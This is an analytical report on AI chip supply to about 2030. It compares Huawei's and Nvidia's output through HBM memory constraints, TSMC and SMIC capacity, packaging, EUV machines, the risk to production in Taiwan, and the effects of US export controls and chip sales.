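Epoch AI's projections to 2028 count only HBM from CXMT and XMC, a much smaller Chinese memory maker, and leave out the stockpile, the smuggling and the 950PR. They start from SemiAnalysis's estimates of how many wafers a month CXMT devotes to HBM at the end of each year: 5,000 in 2025, 30,000 in 2026, 55,000 in 2027 and 100,000 in 2028.

A full year at 30,000 wafers a month would be 360,000 wafers. But CXMT reaches that rate only in December 2026, and with a five-month lag from wafer to finished processor, the processors of 2026 use wafers from August 2025 to July 2026. These two adjustments cut the estimate to a quarter, or about 90,000 wafers. In the model, Huawei gets 75% of these, because other Chinese designers also want HBM. It also gets all of XMC's output, which Epoch AI estimates at a tenth of CXMT's, for a total of about 76,500 wafers.

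Some memory is also lost in manufacturing. CXMT is probably stacking eight layers of memory, and every layer has to work and survive bonding. For illustration, if each layer had a 98% chance of surviving, 85% of eight-layer stacks and 78% of twelve-layer stacks would be usable. More are lost when the stacks are joined to the processor. Epoch AI estimates a final output of 240,000 processors with four stacks each, or only about 13 usable stacks per wafer. At half an H100 each, these processors provide about 120,000 H100-equivalents, while Nvidia's 23 million is nearly 200 times as much.

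Patel and colleagues had forecast 2 million CXMT stacks for 2026. If each holds 16 gigabytes, the total is 32 million gigabytes, close to the roughly 30 million that Epoch AI's model implies for CXMT and XMC together. Both calculations rely on SemiAnalysis's view of CXMT, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

CXMT's yields are still poor. Popa (2026), in *CXMT to start AI memory production*, relayed a Reuters report from October that the company would begin limited production of HBM3E, a more advanced type, within two months. Only 20% to 30% of its chips were usable, compared with about 70% at SK Hynix, the South Korean market leader, and in tests they performed more like the older HBM3. Raising the yield from 25% to 70% would nearly triple CXMT's output from the same number of wafers. In September, Huawei, its rival Cambricon and two other Chinese chip designers raised their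 prices by 20% to 50% as the shortage pushed up memory costs.

### Why the ratio halves by 2028

Epoch AI treats Nvidia's lead in total compute as its lead in usable HBM multiplied by its lead in compute per gigabyte of that HBM. The same method works for memory bandwidth, the speed at which the chips read their memory.

| Nvidia's output divided by Huawei's, domestic HBM only | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
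| Usable HBM | 73 | 11 |
| Compute per gigabyte | 2.7 | 9 |
| Total compute | about 200 | about 100 |
| Bandwidth per gigabyte | 0.96 | 2.9 |
| Total memory bandwidth | 71 | 32 |

A shortage of memory accounts for nearly all of the lead in 2026. Huawei's supply of Chinese HBM is forecast to grow about twelvefold by 2028, to roughly 270 million gigabytes a year. By a rough estimate, extra wafers account for about a sevenfold increase, so yields must also improve by more than half. By then, Huawei's weaker processors contribute almost as much to the lead as the memory shortage does. The absolute gap still grows, from about 23 million H100-equivalents a year in 2026 to nearly 100 million in 2028, when Huawei makes just under one million.

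The rise in Nvidia's compute per gigabyte is uncertain because Nvidia has not settled the design of its Rubin Ultra chip, which Epoch AI expects to dominate Nvidia's output in 2028. Early reports put the chip's memory at a terabyte, but more recent ones suggest much less because Nvidia is also short of HBM. Epoch AI's central guess is 256 gigabytes. A Rubin Ultra with a terabyte of memory and the highest performance Epoch AI considers plausible would have only about 5 times as much compute per gigabyte as Huawei's Ascend 960. Nvidia would then make fewer processors from its HBM, and its total lead would be closer to 55 times than 100 times. The lead stays above 20 times across Epoch AI's uncertainty ranges.

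The halving also depends on leaving out most of Huawei's current output. Counting every source of memory, Nvidia's lead in 2026 is 26-fold rather than 200-fold. If Huawei had only domestic HBM by 2028, its output would be barely higher than in 2026, and Nvidia's lead would roughly quadruple. To hold the ratio at 26, Huawei would need to make about 3.8 million H100-equivalents in 2028, four times what Chinese HBM would support. Another 750,000 chips a year without HBM, each twice as fast as a 950PR, would still leave the ratio near 60. So China's own supply chain is catching up in Epoch AI's model, but Huawei's total output probably falls further behind Nvidia's.

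### Chinese HBM to 2030, and smuggling

Expectations for CXMT have risen fast. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues forecast that its total memory capacity would reach 490,000 wafers a month in 2030. The newer SemiAnalysis figures in Epoch AI's model imply about 500,000 in 2028, with a fifth of that going to HBM. Patel and colleagues also called their CXMT estimate somewhat conservative, and thought China could make tens of millions of HBM stacks a year with less than half of its memory wafers. CXMT had not yet installed the tools to convert ordinary memory lines to HBM, so how fast HBM output grows depends more on that equipment than on wafers.

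Some estimates put China's total memory capacity at 1.4 million wafers a month by the end of 2030. In its optimistic scenario, Epoch AI assumes 2 million, with 30% used for HBM. That would be 18 times as many HBM wafers as at the end of 2026. Huawei could then make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents, or 12% to 18% of what Nvidia is expected to make two years earlier.

The result depends as much on an unannounced chip, Huawei's Ascend 980, as on memory. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei makes only this chip in 2030, and that it has 384 gigabytes of memory and four times the speed of the 960. That would triple the compute per gigabyte. Without this improvement, the same memory would support only 4 to 6 million H100-equivalents. With the improvement but only 1.4 million wafers instead of 2 million, the range is 8 to 13 million.

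Smuggling could not close the gap at any realistic scale. In one case Epoch AI considers, Huawei smuggles ten times its domestic HBM supply in 2028, and its output rises to about 11 million H100-equivalents, 11% of Nvidia's. That much memory would cost over $40 billion and amount to about 13 times the whole 2024 stockpile. A repeat of that stockpile, with Huawei again getting 80% of it, would still raise Huawei's 2028 output by more than half over what domestic memory alone would allow.

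### Larger packages and linked systems

Huawei's 910C has two logic dies of about 665 square millimetres each, many of them made by TSMC. The 950 depends on SMIC, and Huawei reduced its dies to about 400 square millimetres, probably to improve the yield. The 950's specified speed is lower than the 910C's, but Huawei plans to quadruple performance between the 950 and the 970, due in 2028. SMIC's next process should increase transistor density by only about 20%, so most of the gain has to come from putting more silicon in each package, perhaps three times as much. A package with more parts is more likely to fail, and each failure wastes more silicon. TSMC is also enlarging its packages, by a factor of about 2.5 between 2026 and 2028, so Nvidia will also gain from larger packages, and its silicon is denser.

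Huawei is closer to Nvidia in linking processors together. Nvidia's standard rack joins 72 chips with a network that lets all of them send data at full speed at once. Huawei's CloudMatrix joins 384 with the same kind of network, and its Atlas 950 SuperPoD, due in late 2026, joins 8,192. A full-speed network isn't feasible at that size, so Huawei uses a hierarchy of 64 chips in a rack, 16 racks in a pod, and eight pods in a system. Nearby chips communicate quickly, but data for distant chips passes through shared links that can become congested.

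This works well for the many large models that consist of separate parts called experts, only a few of which handle each piece of text. Spreading the experts over thousands of chips gives each chip less to hold, and the messages between chips are small. It is hard to judge whether a SuperPoD performs well on other work, because Huawei has not published how much data can move between distant chips.

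李 (2026), in *刚刚，华为昇腾960超节点提前登场*, reports Huawei's claim that its linking technology raises the share of rated speed that training can use from 20% to 35% in clusters of 100,000 chips. 财经网's *华为全联接大会2026启幕* (2026) gives a larger improvement, 2.75 times, from a simulation by Huawei's own laboratory. If the smaller improvement, 1.75 times, applied to every Ascend chip and Nvidia's efficiency stayed the same, Nvidia's lead in 2026 would shrink from 26 times to about 15 times.

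Linked systems also need the same scarce processors. Huawei has shipped more than 1,000 of these systems to over 370 customers, according to AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026), but did not give their sizes. If each had 384 chips, 1,000 systems would contain 384,000 processors.

### Software

CANN, the software that developers use to program Ascend chips, is years behind Nvidia's. When the Chinese AI company DeepSeek tried to train a model on Ascend, it could not complete a run even with Huawei's engineers on site, and went back to Nvidia chips. DeepSeek's researchers found that a 910C performs about 60% as well as an H100, although its rated speed is about 80% of the H100's. That suggests reducing Huawei's output in H100-equivalents by roughly a quarter, at least for that chip.

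The discount could shrink. Huawei promised to make CANN open source by the end of 2025, and 财经网 reports that outsiders now make up 61% of CANN's developers. Chinese AI companies that cannot get enough Nvidia chips also have good reason to find and fix the problems. But CANN had only about 5,270 monthly active developers in September 2026, and Chinese companies still choose Nvidia chips when they can get them.

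### LogicFolding

Huawei's main plan for the 2030s is LogicFolding, which stacks one layer of logic on another. SMIC's transistors stay the same size, but two layers fit up to twice as many into the same footprint. Some signals also travel a short distance up or down instead of a long one across the chip, which saves time and power. The two layers need very dense connections, so factories join the layers' copper contacts directly, a process called hybrid bonding.

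The first product is a phone chip in 2026, for which Huawei reports a 54% increase in density. Huawei also reports 41% less power and a 13% higher peak speed, but it measured these in different settings, so a phone would not get both at once. Phones are a sensible place to start. In Epoch AI's comparison, requiring two good layers lowers the yield from 70% to about 49% for a phone chip and from 12% to about 1% for an AI chip, before any bonding failures. Huawei could improve on that by testing layers before joining them or by folding smaller pieces, but heat is also a problem for AI processors, which use hundreds of watts compared with perhaps 10 for a phone chip.

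The first folded Ascend, the 990, is due in 2030. Huawei plans for the density of its phone chips to rise slowly until then, and to jump from 292 to 400 million transistors per square millimetre in 2031. Two layers of SMIC's current silicon would provide at most about 310 million, so the jump probably requires a third layer, denser circuits or both. The two-layer stage looks achievable, because China has large packaging companies and export controls do not cover most of the bonding tools. But the controls do restrict some of the tools that matter most for yield and for adding layers.

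Nvidia is reportedly planning stacked logic for 2028, on TSMC's 1.6-nanometre-class process. Epoch AI calculates that this would fit over 500 million transistors into a square millimetre, nearly four times as many as an unfolded Ascend chip of that year. LogicFolding could make Huawei's chips much better in the 2030s, but it doubles the amount of good silicon each chip needs and does not directly increase the supply of HBM.

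### The accelerated Ascend schedule

Huawei originally planned to release the Ascend 960 in the fourth quarter of 2027, according to TrendForce's *Huawei Unveils Ascend 950 with In-House HBM in 2026* (2025). In September 2026 the company split the chip into two versions and brought both releases forward, the 960DT to the first quarter of 2027 and the 960PR to the third. The 970 is due in 2028 and the 980 in 2029. The 960DT has about the same rated speed as Nvidia's H100, so Huawei would reach that level more than four years after Nvidia did.

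Epoch AI's model predates the announcement, but its totals would hardly change. When HBM limits production, total compute depends on how much each chip provides per gigabyte, and the 960 provides no more than the 950DT. The 960 has 288 gigabytes of memory, according to HardverFokusz.hu's *Huawei* (2026). The version of the 950DT that Epoch AI assumes for 2026 has half the 960's speed but only a third of its memory. A fixed supply of HBM would therefore provide about a third less compute in 960s than in 950DTs, unless Huawei also sells a version of the 960 with less memory.

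The 960PR might be an exception. Shilov (2026) reports in *Huawei details AI accelerator roadmap, pulls in next-generation Ascend NPUs* that the chip's speed on four-bit numbers is double what Huawei had led people to expect. Epoch AI's H100-equivalents use eight-bit speeds, so they would not reflect this gain. Production volume is also hard to infer from the earlier dates. Peddie (2026) notes in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* that Huawei admitted at the same event that supply cannot keep up.

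Huawei had planned to link 15,488 Ascend 960 chips in one system, but the version it presented links 4,096. The smaller system's total rated speed is about that of 4,000 H100s.

### Rival forecasts

*China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire's analysis for the American think tank the Council on Foreign Relations, puts Huawei's output at 5% of Nvidia's in 2025, 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027. These widely quoted figures come from the more aggressive of two cases, in which Huawei makes 800,000 processors in 2025, 2 million in 2026 and 4 million in 2027. The median case has half as many processors and puts Huawei's output at 1% of Nvidia's in 2027. Epoch AI's later estimates match the aggressive case for 2025 and fall midway between the two cases for 2026.

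McGuire assumed these processor counts instead of deriving them from the supply of memory. Four million 950DTs in 2027 would need at least 384 million gigabytes of HBM, but Epoch AI's model implies only 270 million for Huawei even in 2028. The aggressive case for 2027 therefore requires a lot of smuggled memory or a lot of chips without HBM. Huawei's share still falls, because McGuire expects Nvidia to make 50% more processors each year and to keep improving them.

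The investment firm Bernstein appears to disagree completely. Its *中国AI芯片大报告* forecasts that Chinese suppliers will have 55% of the home market for AI chips by 2027, up from 17% in 2023, and Forkast reports that the firm expects domestic supply to exceed demand in 2028. The trade site Aigazine gives the amounts as $39 billion of Chinese output for a $69 billion market in 2027, and $91 billion for an $88 billion market in 2028. The 2028 forecast depends on output growing to 2.3 times its 2027 level while demand grows by 28%.

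Bernstein also assumes a different bottleneck, having considered chip factories and advanced packaging the main limits in 2025. It expects new 7-nanometre capacity to remove the shortage. If HBM is the main limit instead, that capacity would produce silicon that Huawei and others lack the memory to turn into finished processors.

Still, much of the apparent disagreement arises because some forecasts are in dollars and others are in computing power. Epoch AI guesses that a 950DT costs about $20,000, or $40,000 per H100-equivalent. At that price, $91 billion buys about 2.3 million H100-equivalents, around 2% of Nvidia's expected output in 2028. At half that price, it would buy about 5%. China could satisfy its own market as Bernstein measures it and still produce a small fraction of Nvidia's output of computing power.

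Morgan Stanley's forecasts raise the same issue, since they combine high self-sufficiency with modest production by assuming fairly modest demand. Its *China's AI Accelerators* forecasts that China will supply 86% of its own AI processors by 2030. Another Morgan Stanley forecast, reported by index.vn, puts the share at 76%, with production of 50,000 advanced wafers a month, a yield of about 50%, and a market of $67 billion. Bernstein's figure for Chinese output in 2028 is larger than that entire market. Production of 50,000 wafers a month would also meet less than a fifth of the demand that Goldman's growth rate implies for 2030, although Goldman counts all advanced chips, not only AI processors.

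Domestic chips' market share can also rise without an increase in production. TrendForce's *China's Aggressive Push for High-End AI Chip Autonomy* (2026) forecasts that domestic chips will take nearly 90% of China's high-end market in 2026, far above Bernstein's 55% for 2027. Yet TrendForce's *2026 China AI Chip Industry* describes severe constraints on advanced logic, HBM and packaging, and a widening gap between demand and supply. A high domestic share and a shortage can coexist because few foreign chips are reaching China. The share is therefore weak evidence that Chinese companies have the compute they want.

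### Beyond Huawei and Nvidia

DIGITIMES's *China high-end AI accelerator market 2026* estimates that Chinese companies will ship 2.12 million high-end AI processors in 2026, more than double the 2025 number, and that Huawei will have more than half the market. If DIGITIMES and Epoch AI count the same processors, Cambricon and the other designers account for about 600,000 of them. MetaX, one of those other designers, says its C600 chip has been in mass production since May using an entirely domestic process (Ma 2026, *China's chip push gains momentum*, in the state-run Global Times).

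These companies compete with Huawei for the same HBM, so their faster growth would not necessarily increase the Chinese total. Cambricon's latest sales missed expectations as chip supply tightened. Epoch AI puts Huawei's share of China's domestic AI compute at about 80%. That share implies a national total of about 1.1 million H100-equivalents for 2026, which Nvidia exceeds by a factor of about 21, compared with 26 for Huawei alone.

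The allied total needs a larger correction because it counts only Nvidia's processors. In Epoch AI's model, Nvidia uses 52% of the world's HBM in 2026, and almost all of the rest goes into other allied companies' processors. If those processors delivered as much compute per gigabyte as Nvidia's, including them would nearly double the allied total and bring the ratio to about 40.

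## Chip manufacturing in the United States and allied countries

Google, Amazon and AMD also design AI processors, but none publishes complete production figures. Epoch AI uses the revenue of Broadcom, which helps design Google's chips and orders them from TSMC, to estimate Google's purchases. The ratio of about 40 between allied and Chinese output is based on the assumption that these companies' processors do as much computing per gigabyte of HBM as Nvidia's. The chips' rated speeds allow a closer estimate.

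In Epoch AI's model, Nvidia's 2026 processors contain about 1.7 billion gigabytes of HBM, which leaves about 1.55 billion for other companies' processors. Google's TPU v7 performs about 24 trillion eight-bit operations a second per gigabyte of memory, and Amazon's Trainium3 and AMD's MI355X perform about 17.5 trillion, according to their makers' ratings. Nvidia's 2026 output averages 27 trillion. The remaining memory would support 14 to 19 million H100-equivalents. Adding Nvidia's 23 million gives an allied total of 37 to 42 million, which is 34 to 38 times the Chinese total of about 1.1 million.

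Packaging data suggest a similar split. *Masters of the Supply Chain* (Creative Strategies) reports that Nvidia has secured about 650,000 wafers of TSMC's advanced packaging for 2026, roughly half of expected output. The memory-based estimate could be too low. Figures in *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026) imply HBM demand of about 4.3 billion gigabytes in 2026, a third more than the supply in Epoch AI's model. If all the extra memory went into other companies' processors that year, the allied total would be 47 to 55 million, but some of it will probably go into processors finished in 2027.

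### Wafers, packaging and memory

Packaging capacity is easy to confuse with logic and HBM capacity because the industry measures all three in wafers. In CoWoS, TSMC's main packaging method for AI chips, a separate wafer provides a thin layer of wiring that connects each processor to the HBM beside it. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) tracks the amount of advanced logic, packaging and HBM used by Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD.

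| | Advanced logic | CoWoS packaging | HBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main suppliers | TSMC | TSMC | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron |
| The four designers' share of supply in late 2025 | about 11% | 80–85% | nearly all |
| Period as a main limit | from 2026 | late 2024 to early 2025 | 2025 to at least 2027 |

Packaging stopped being the main limit because TSMC expanded its capacity quickly. Epoch AI uses estimates of 13,000 to 16,000 CoWoS wafers a month at the end of 2023 and 65,000 to 75,000 at the end of 2025. TechSoda's *Cortex Advisory Research Note #3* cites a TrendForce forecast of 120,000 to 140,000 by the end of 2026, with the shortfall against demand shrinking from about 20% to 10% during the year.

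Sources disagree about what limits output now. Epoch AI and TechSoda name high-bandwidth memory (HBM), while Chiam and colleagues name both memory and TSMC's 3-nanometre wafers. TSMC's managers said in January that their own wafers were the main bottleneck, according to Statementdog's *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2025 Q4 法說會逐字稿*. Chiam and colleagues calculate that TSMC could make about 700,000 more of Nvidia's Rubin processors in 2026 by diverting a quarter of the 3-nanometre wafers meant for smartphones. Those processors would need about 200 million gigabytes of HBM, around 5% of the year's demand, and memory makers have already sold nearly everything they can make. Memory is therefore probably the tighter limit in 2026.

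Memory makers could convert ordinary memory lines to HBM, but a gigabyte of HBM takes about three times as much wafer capacity as a gigabyte of ordinary memory, and the newest generation, HBM4, takes nearly four times as much. HBM is about 9% of the memory that customers want in 2026, but at the three-to-one ratio it would use nearly a quarter of the wafers. Ordinary memory has also become so expensive that it earns about as much as HBM, which removes the usual reason to convert.

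Logic chips will become harder to get as AI takes up the remaining manufacturing capacity. AI chips take just under 60% of TSMC's 3-nanometre wafers in 2026, and Chiam and colleagues expect 86% in 2027. That shift would give AI nearly 50% more wafers even if TSMC added no capacity. Only 14% would then be left for other products, so from 2028 growth has to come from new factories or newer processes. New factories are slow to add because TSMC has run out of cleanroom, the dust-free space where the machines stand. Memory makers have the same problem. Upcurious' *Which AI Bottleneck Matters Most Right Now?* reports that Micron attributes the memory shortage to a lack of cleanrooms and expects it to last beyond 2026.

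By around 2030, the supply of ASML's EUV machines may limit AI chip production. Kandek (2026) gives figures from an interview with Dylan Patel, the head of SemiAnalysis. Making enough Rubin processors to draw one gigawatt takes about 55,000 3-nanometre wafers, 6,000 5-nanometre wafers and 170,000 memory wafers. These wafers need about two million EUV exposures, which 3.5 machines can do in a year. About 300 machines are in use, and ASML ships about 70 a year, which might rise to slightly more than 100 by 2030. If shipments rose steadily, factories would have about 730 machines at the end of 2030, enough to make roughly 200 gigawatts of processors a year.

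That ceiling assumes that chipmakers use every EUV machine for AI chips and none for phone or PC chips. The 3-nanometre wafers going to AI in 2026 would be enough for only about 11 gigawatts of Rubin processors, although Nvidia's older Blackwell chips add to that. EUV machines would therefore become the main limit only if demand for AI chips grew many times over. Such growth is conceivable, since OpenAI has spoken of adding a gigawatt every week, which alone would use a quarter of the 2030 ceiling.

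ASML is already short of capacity. According to Gore-Langton's *ASML posts record quarter as AI demand outpaces expansion plans* (2026), it had planned to raise output by 30% in 2027 and perhaps another 30% in 2028. Evertiq's *ASML expects demand to outstrip supply in 2027 and 2028* (2026) reports that the company now considers its planned capacity for both years insufficient and is looking for ways to expand it. If both increases applied to EUV machines, annual shipments would reach about 118 in 2028, more than Patel expected for 2030. But the number of machines in use at the end of 2030 would be only about 12% higher, because most of those machines would have been delivered anyway.

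### TSMC's factories

The allies lead in logic chips, with TSMC's 3-nanometre process alone providing about three times as many transistors as all of SMIC's advanced lines, before accounting for SMIC's much heavier yield losses. Chiam and colleagues estimate that smartphones will use 437,000 TSMC 3-nanometre wafers in 2026, at most about two fifths of the process's total output. TSMC must therefore make more than a million of these wafers a year, or about 90,000 a month. SMIC's total advanced capacity should be about 60,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026, and Epoch AI estimates that its best process has half the transistor density of TSMC's 3-nanometre process.

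TSMC gave most of the following dates in its October 2026 results call, which 张 transcribes in *台积电法说会*.

| Site | Process | Volume production |
|---|---|---|
| Arizona, first factory | 4 nm | since late 2024 |
| Hsinchu and Kaohsiung, Taiwan | 2 nm | since late 2025 |
| Tainan, Taiwan, new factory | 3 nm | first half of 2027 |
| Arizona, second factory | 3 nm | third quarter of 2027 |
| Tainan, a further factory | 3 nm | first half of 2028 |
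| Japan, second factory | 3 nm | 2028 |

TSMC expects its yearly 2-nanometre capacity to more than double in 2027 and plans to start volume production of its 1.4-nanometre-class process in 2028. Its German factory will make older kinds of chip for cars and industry, and the capacity it is adding at its first Japanese factory is for image sensors, so neither will produce AI processors.

The largest foreign expansion is TSMC's in Arizona. Chief executive C.C. Wei announced another $100 billion for the site in July 2026, bringing the total to $265 billion (*Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*, 2026). The money should pay for at least four more factories, some for 2-nanometre and finer chips and some for packaging, but Wei gave no dates and said the schedule would depend on the market. The earlier phases have firmer dates. *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial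 hurdles* (Chen, 2026) reports that machines will start arriving at the third factory in September 2027. If that factory takes as long to equip as the second, it will start production around the middle of 2028. The fifth phase was due to break ground on 4 December 2026, according to *TSMC Schedules Fifth Arizona Expansion Phase; Second Fab Targets 2027 3-Nanometer Output* (EconoTimes, 2026).

Even so, most of TSMC's growth will be in Taiwan. Over the next several years it plans 13 advanced chip and packaging factories there, and five or six abroad. It is also considering Texas, where it might run a factory for Terafab, Elon Musk's chipmaking project. TSMC expects to spend $60 billion to $64 billion on new capacity in 2026. For 2027, Goldman Sachs forecasts $85 billion and UBS forecasts $90 billion. Goldman forecasts that all Chinese chipmakers together will spend $82 billion in 2030, less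 than either bank's forecast for TSMC in 2027.

### Other chipmakers and government support

The other allied makers of advanced logic chips supply far fewer AI processors than TSMC. Samsung is building a 2-nanometre factory in Taylor, Texas, and has won orders for two generations of Tesla's AI chips, although TSMC will make some of them too. Intel began volume production on its 1.8-nanometre-class process in Arizona in 2025 but has put off its first Ohio factory until 2030 or 2031. Intel may matter sooner in packaging, as Chiam and colleagues report that Google and Amazon are starting to use its alternative to CoWoS for some of their processors. The Japanese start-up Rapidus plans to begin mass production of 2-nanometre chips in Hokkaido in fiscal year 2027, but it has never made chips commercially.

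Memory makers plan their main capacity additions for 2027 and 2028. By the end of 2025, SK Hynix had announced plans to open the first factory of a new complex in Yongin, South Korea, in 2027, and Samsung had announced plans to start operating a fifth factory at Pyeongtaek in 2028. Micron expected the first wafers from a new Idaho factory in mid-2027 and planned to produce HBM in Hiroshima from about 2028. SK Hynix also planned to package HBM in Indiana from the second half of 2028. These dates fit Epoch AI's expectation that the HBM shortage will last through 2027, since a new factory takes months to reach full output. Some customers have offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines and even for its EUV machines.

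Governments are paying part of the cost of new chip factories. The American CHIPS Act of 2022 provided $39 billion in manufacturing grants, of which TSMC can receive up to $6.6 billion, about 2.5% of its planned Arizona spending. The tax credit is worth far more. In 2025, Congress raised it from 25% to 35% of qualifying investment, but as enacted it covers only projects begun by the end of 2026. Japan has promised about ¥1.2 trillion for TSMC's two factories there and had committed about ¥1.7 trillion to Rapidus by 2025. Germany is giving €5 billion to TSMC's Dresden factory, about half the factory's cost. South Korea relies mainly on tax credits, which it raised to 20% for large chipmakers in 2025.

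### Forecasts of capacity by country

The best-known forecast of where advanced chips will come from is now out of date. In *Emerging Resilience in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2024), the Semiconductor Industry Association, the American industry's lobby group, and Boston Consulting Group projected each country's share of world capacity for logic chips finer than 10 nanometres:

| | 2022 | 2032 |
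|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | 69% | 47% |
| United States | 0% | 28% |
| South Korea | 31% | 9% |
| Europe | 0% | 6% |
| Japan | 0% | 5% |
| China | 0% | 2% |

The forecast that China will have 2% of the world's advanced chipmaking capacity is hard to reconcile with newer forecasts. Goldman Sachs's assumptions imply that SMIC alone will be able to make at least 195,000 advanced wafers a month by the end of 2030. If that were 2% of the world's capacity, the world would be able to make almost 10 million advanced wafers a month, about as many wafers as China now makes of all kinds. Either Goldman's forecast is far too high or China's share will be several times larger than 2%.

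The American figure of 28% is less clearly wrong. TSMC planned to spend $65 billion in Arizona when the forecast came out and has since committed to four times as much, which suggests a higher share. But Intel has cut back its plans, and TSMC is also expanding quickly in Taiwan. In 2025, before adding the latest $100 billion to its commitment, TSMC said that about 30% of its capacity at 2 nanometres and finer would eventually be in Arizona.

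The European Union set a target in 2023 of making 20% of the world's chips by value by 2030. In *The EU's strategy for microchips* (2025), the European Court of Auditors said the EU was very unlikely to meet this target and cited the European Commission's forecast of 11.7%, up from 9.8% in 2022. The expected shortfall matters little for AI processors, because most of Europe's planned factories would make chips for cars and industry. Europe contributes to allied AI output mainly through ASML.

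Yole expects China to have 30% of the world's contract chipmaking capacity in 2030 and the world total to grow by only 4.3% a year, according to CRN Asia's *China could overtake Taiwan as world's biggest chip manufacturer by 2030*. These forecasts imply that China's capacity would grow by 84% between 2024 and 2030, and everyone else's by 14%. TSMC plans to double its 2-nanometre output in a single year, but this would add little to the world total because most capacity is for older chips. The same article reports that American companies account for 57% of the world's demand for wafers, while only about 10% of capacity is in the United States.

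### The dependence on Taiwan

At present, a blockade of Taiwan or a war over it would stop nearly all allied production of AI processors. TSMC's Arizona factory makes 4-nanometre wafers for Nvidia's Blackwell chips, but almost all the packaging capacity is in Taiwan. Intel in the United States and packaging firms in South Korea could finish some processors, though probably only a small fraction.

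At 2026 rates, every ten days of lost allied output would equal a year of Chinese production. If 5% of allied output survived, it would still amount to about 2 million H100-equivalents a year, more than China's 1.1 million. If less than about 3% survived, China would add more compute each year than all the allied countries combined, provided its own factories kept running. The allied lead in installed compute would last longer, because processors already in American data centres would keep working.

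How long the loss lasted would depend on whether the factories survived. Taiwan imports nearly all its fuel and stores only about eleven days' supply of natural gas, its main source of electricity, so even a short blockade could force factories to shut down. They could restart once fuel and materials arrived, though wafers in progress might be ruined. If the factories were destroyed, replacing Taiwan's contract chipmaking would take at least three years and $350 billion, the Semiconductor Industry Association and Boston Consulting Group estimated in *Strengthening the Global Semiconductor Supply Chain in an Uncertain Era* (2021). They also estimated that a one-year halt would cost electronics makers $490 billion in sales. Both figures predate the AI boom and are probably too low now. TSMC's Arizona site alone is due to cost $265 billion.

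Bloomberg Economics estimated in 2024 that a war would cost the world economy about $10 trillion, or 10% of its output, in the first year, and that a blockade would cost about 5%. Its model combined the loss of chips with disrupted trade and a financial shock. Neither that study nor the 2021 one estimated lost AI compute.

Factories outside Taiwan should reduce the loss by the early 2030s, but how much depends on packaging as well as wafers. The 2024 forecast for 2032 implies that 53% of the world's advanced logic capacity would be outside Taiwan. Much of that would belong to Samsung and Intel, and a processor designed for TSMC's process needs a lengthy redesign before another company can make it. The 30% of TSMC's advanced wafers that would be made abroad is therefore a better guide to the first year. If AI chips normally used 60% of TSMC's advanced wafers and got every wafer made abroad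 in a crisis, half of AI chip production could continue. But if packaging plants outside Taiwan could handle only a fifth of normal AI chip output, production would fall by 80%, however many wafers TSMC's Arizona factories made.

TSMC's planned packaging plants in Arizona would therefore protect allied output more than another wafer factory would, at least until packaging capacity matches wafer capacity. 张's *台积电Q3净利润7631亿元新台币超预期* links to a report that TSMC has also given the American chipmaker GlobalFoundries a $2 billion order for the wiring layers used in CoWoS, which American factories will make for the first time. HBM depends less on Taiwan because most of it comes from South Korea. But Micron makes much of its memory in Taiwan, and each stack of SK Hynix's HBM4 sits on a logic chip from TSMC.

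## How export controls enter the forecasts

Most forecasts of China's AI inputs depend on an assumption about export controls. China could not meet Goldman Sachs's forecast for 2035 if its factories could no longer buy or repair ASML's machines. Epoch AI's projection for Huawei in 2028 would be far too low if Samsung could legally sell HBM to China again. Governments can change these controls quickly, but the effects take from weeks to a decade to appear.

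| Control on | What it limits | Time to take effect | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished chips | Processors that China can import | Months | Sales need a licence; Washington has approved some |
| HBM | Processors that China can finish | One to two years | In force since the end of 2024 |
| Chipmaking tools and servicing | Capacity of Chinese factories | Years, mostly in the 2030s | No EUV; some DUV sales continue; a stricter bill is before Congress |
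| Remote use of chips abroad | Compute that Chinese firms can rent | About three months | In force since 19 November 2026 |

Processor controls act fastest because an imported processor can be running in a data centre within weeks. Memory controls act more slowly because buyers can stockpile. The HBM that Chinese firms bought beforehand should last Huawei until the end of 2026, two years after the controls began. Tool controls act slowest. A factory keeps the machines it already has, so a ban on new ones mainly reduces the capacity it can add in later years. A ban on repairs and spare parts would take effect sooner.

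The United States began restricting chipmaking tools under the first Trump administration. In October 2022 it banned exports to China of AI chips at least as capable as Nvidia's A100. Other rules stop Chinese designers from having advanced AI chips made abroad, though McGuire notes that TSMC illicitly made nearly three million dies for Huawei's Ascend processors in 2023 and 2024. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have set up a worldwide licensing system for AI chips. The Trump administration never enforced the rule, and on 8 December 2025 it announced that it would let Nvidia sell China the H200, which has more than six times the processing power of the best chip previously allowed.

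### What chip sales would do to the lead

IFP's *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025) estimated how sales of a different chip, the B30A, would change the American lead in 2026. The B30A was to have half the performance of Nvidia's flagship B300 at about half the price. A buyer could match a B300 cluster by connecting twice as many B30As, and IFP estimated that a training cluster built this way would cost only about 20% more.

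IFP assumed that in 2026 American companies would produce chips equivalent to 6.89 million B300s and Chinese companies would produce the equivalent of 167,000. It also assumed that three quarters of the American chips that did not go to China would stay in the United States and the rest would go to its partners. With no exports to China and no smuggling, the United States gets the equivalent of 5.17 million B300s and China gets 167,000, a ratio of 31 to 1. The Chinese quantities for the other cases can be calculated from the same assumptions.

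| Case for 2026 | New Chinese compute (B300-equivalents) | American lead |
|---|---|---|
| No exports, no smuggling | 167,000 | 31 |
| No exports, 4% of American chips smuggled | 443,000 | 11–12 |
| B30A sales at Nvidia's pre-2022 share of revenue from China | 1.3 million | 3.3–4.0 |
| Heaviest sales, including chips like the B30A from other American firms | more than the United States | 0.9 |

The lead falls steeply because China's own output is small. Smuggling 4% of American chips would bring China 276,000 B300-equivalents, more than its entire domestic production in this model. A forecast that leaves out smuggling can therefore be badly wrong about China's supply even if its estimate of American supply is nearly right.

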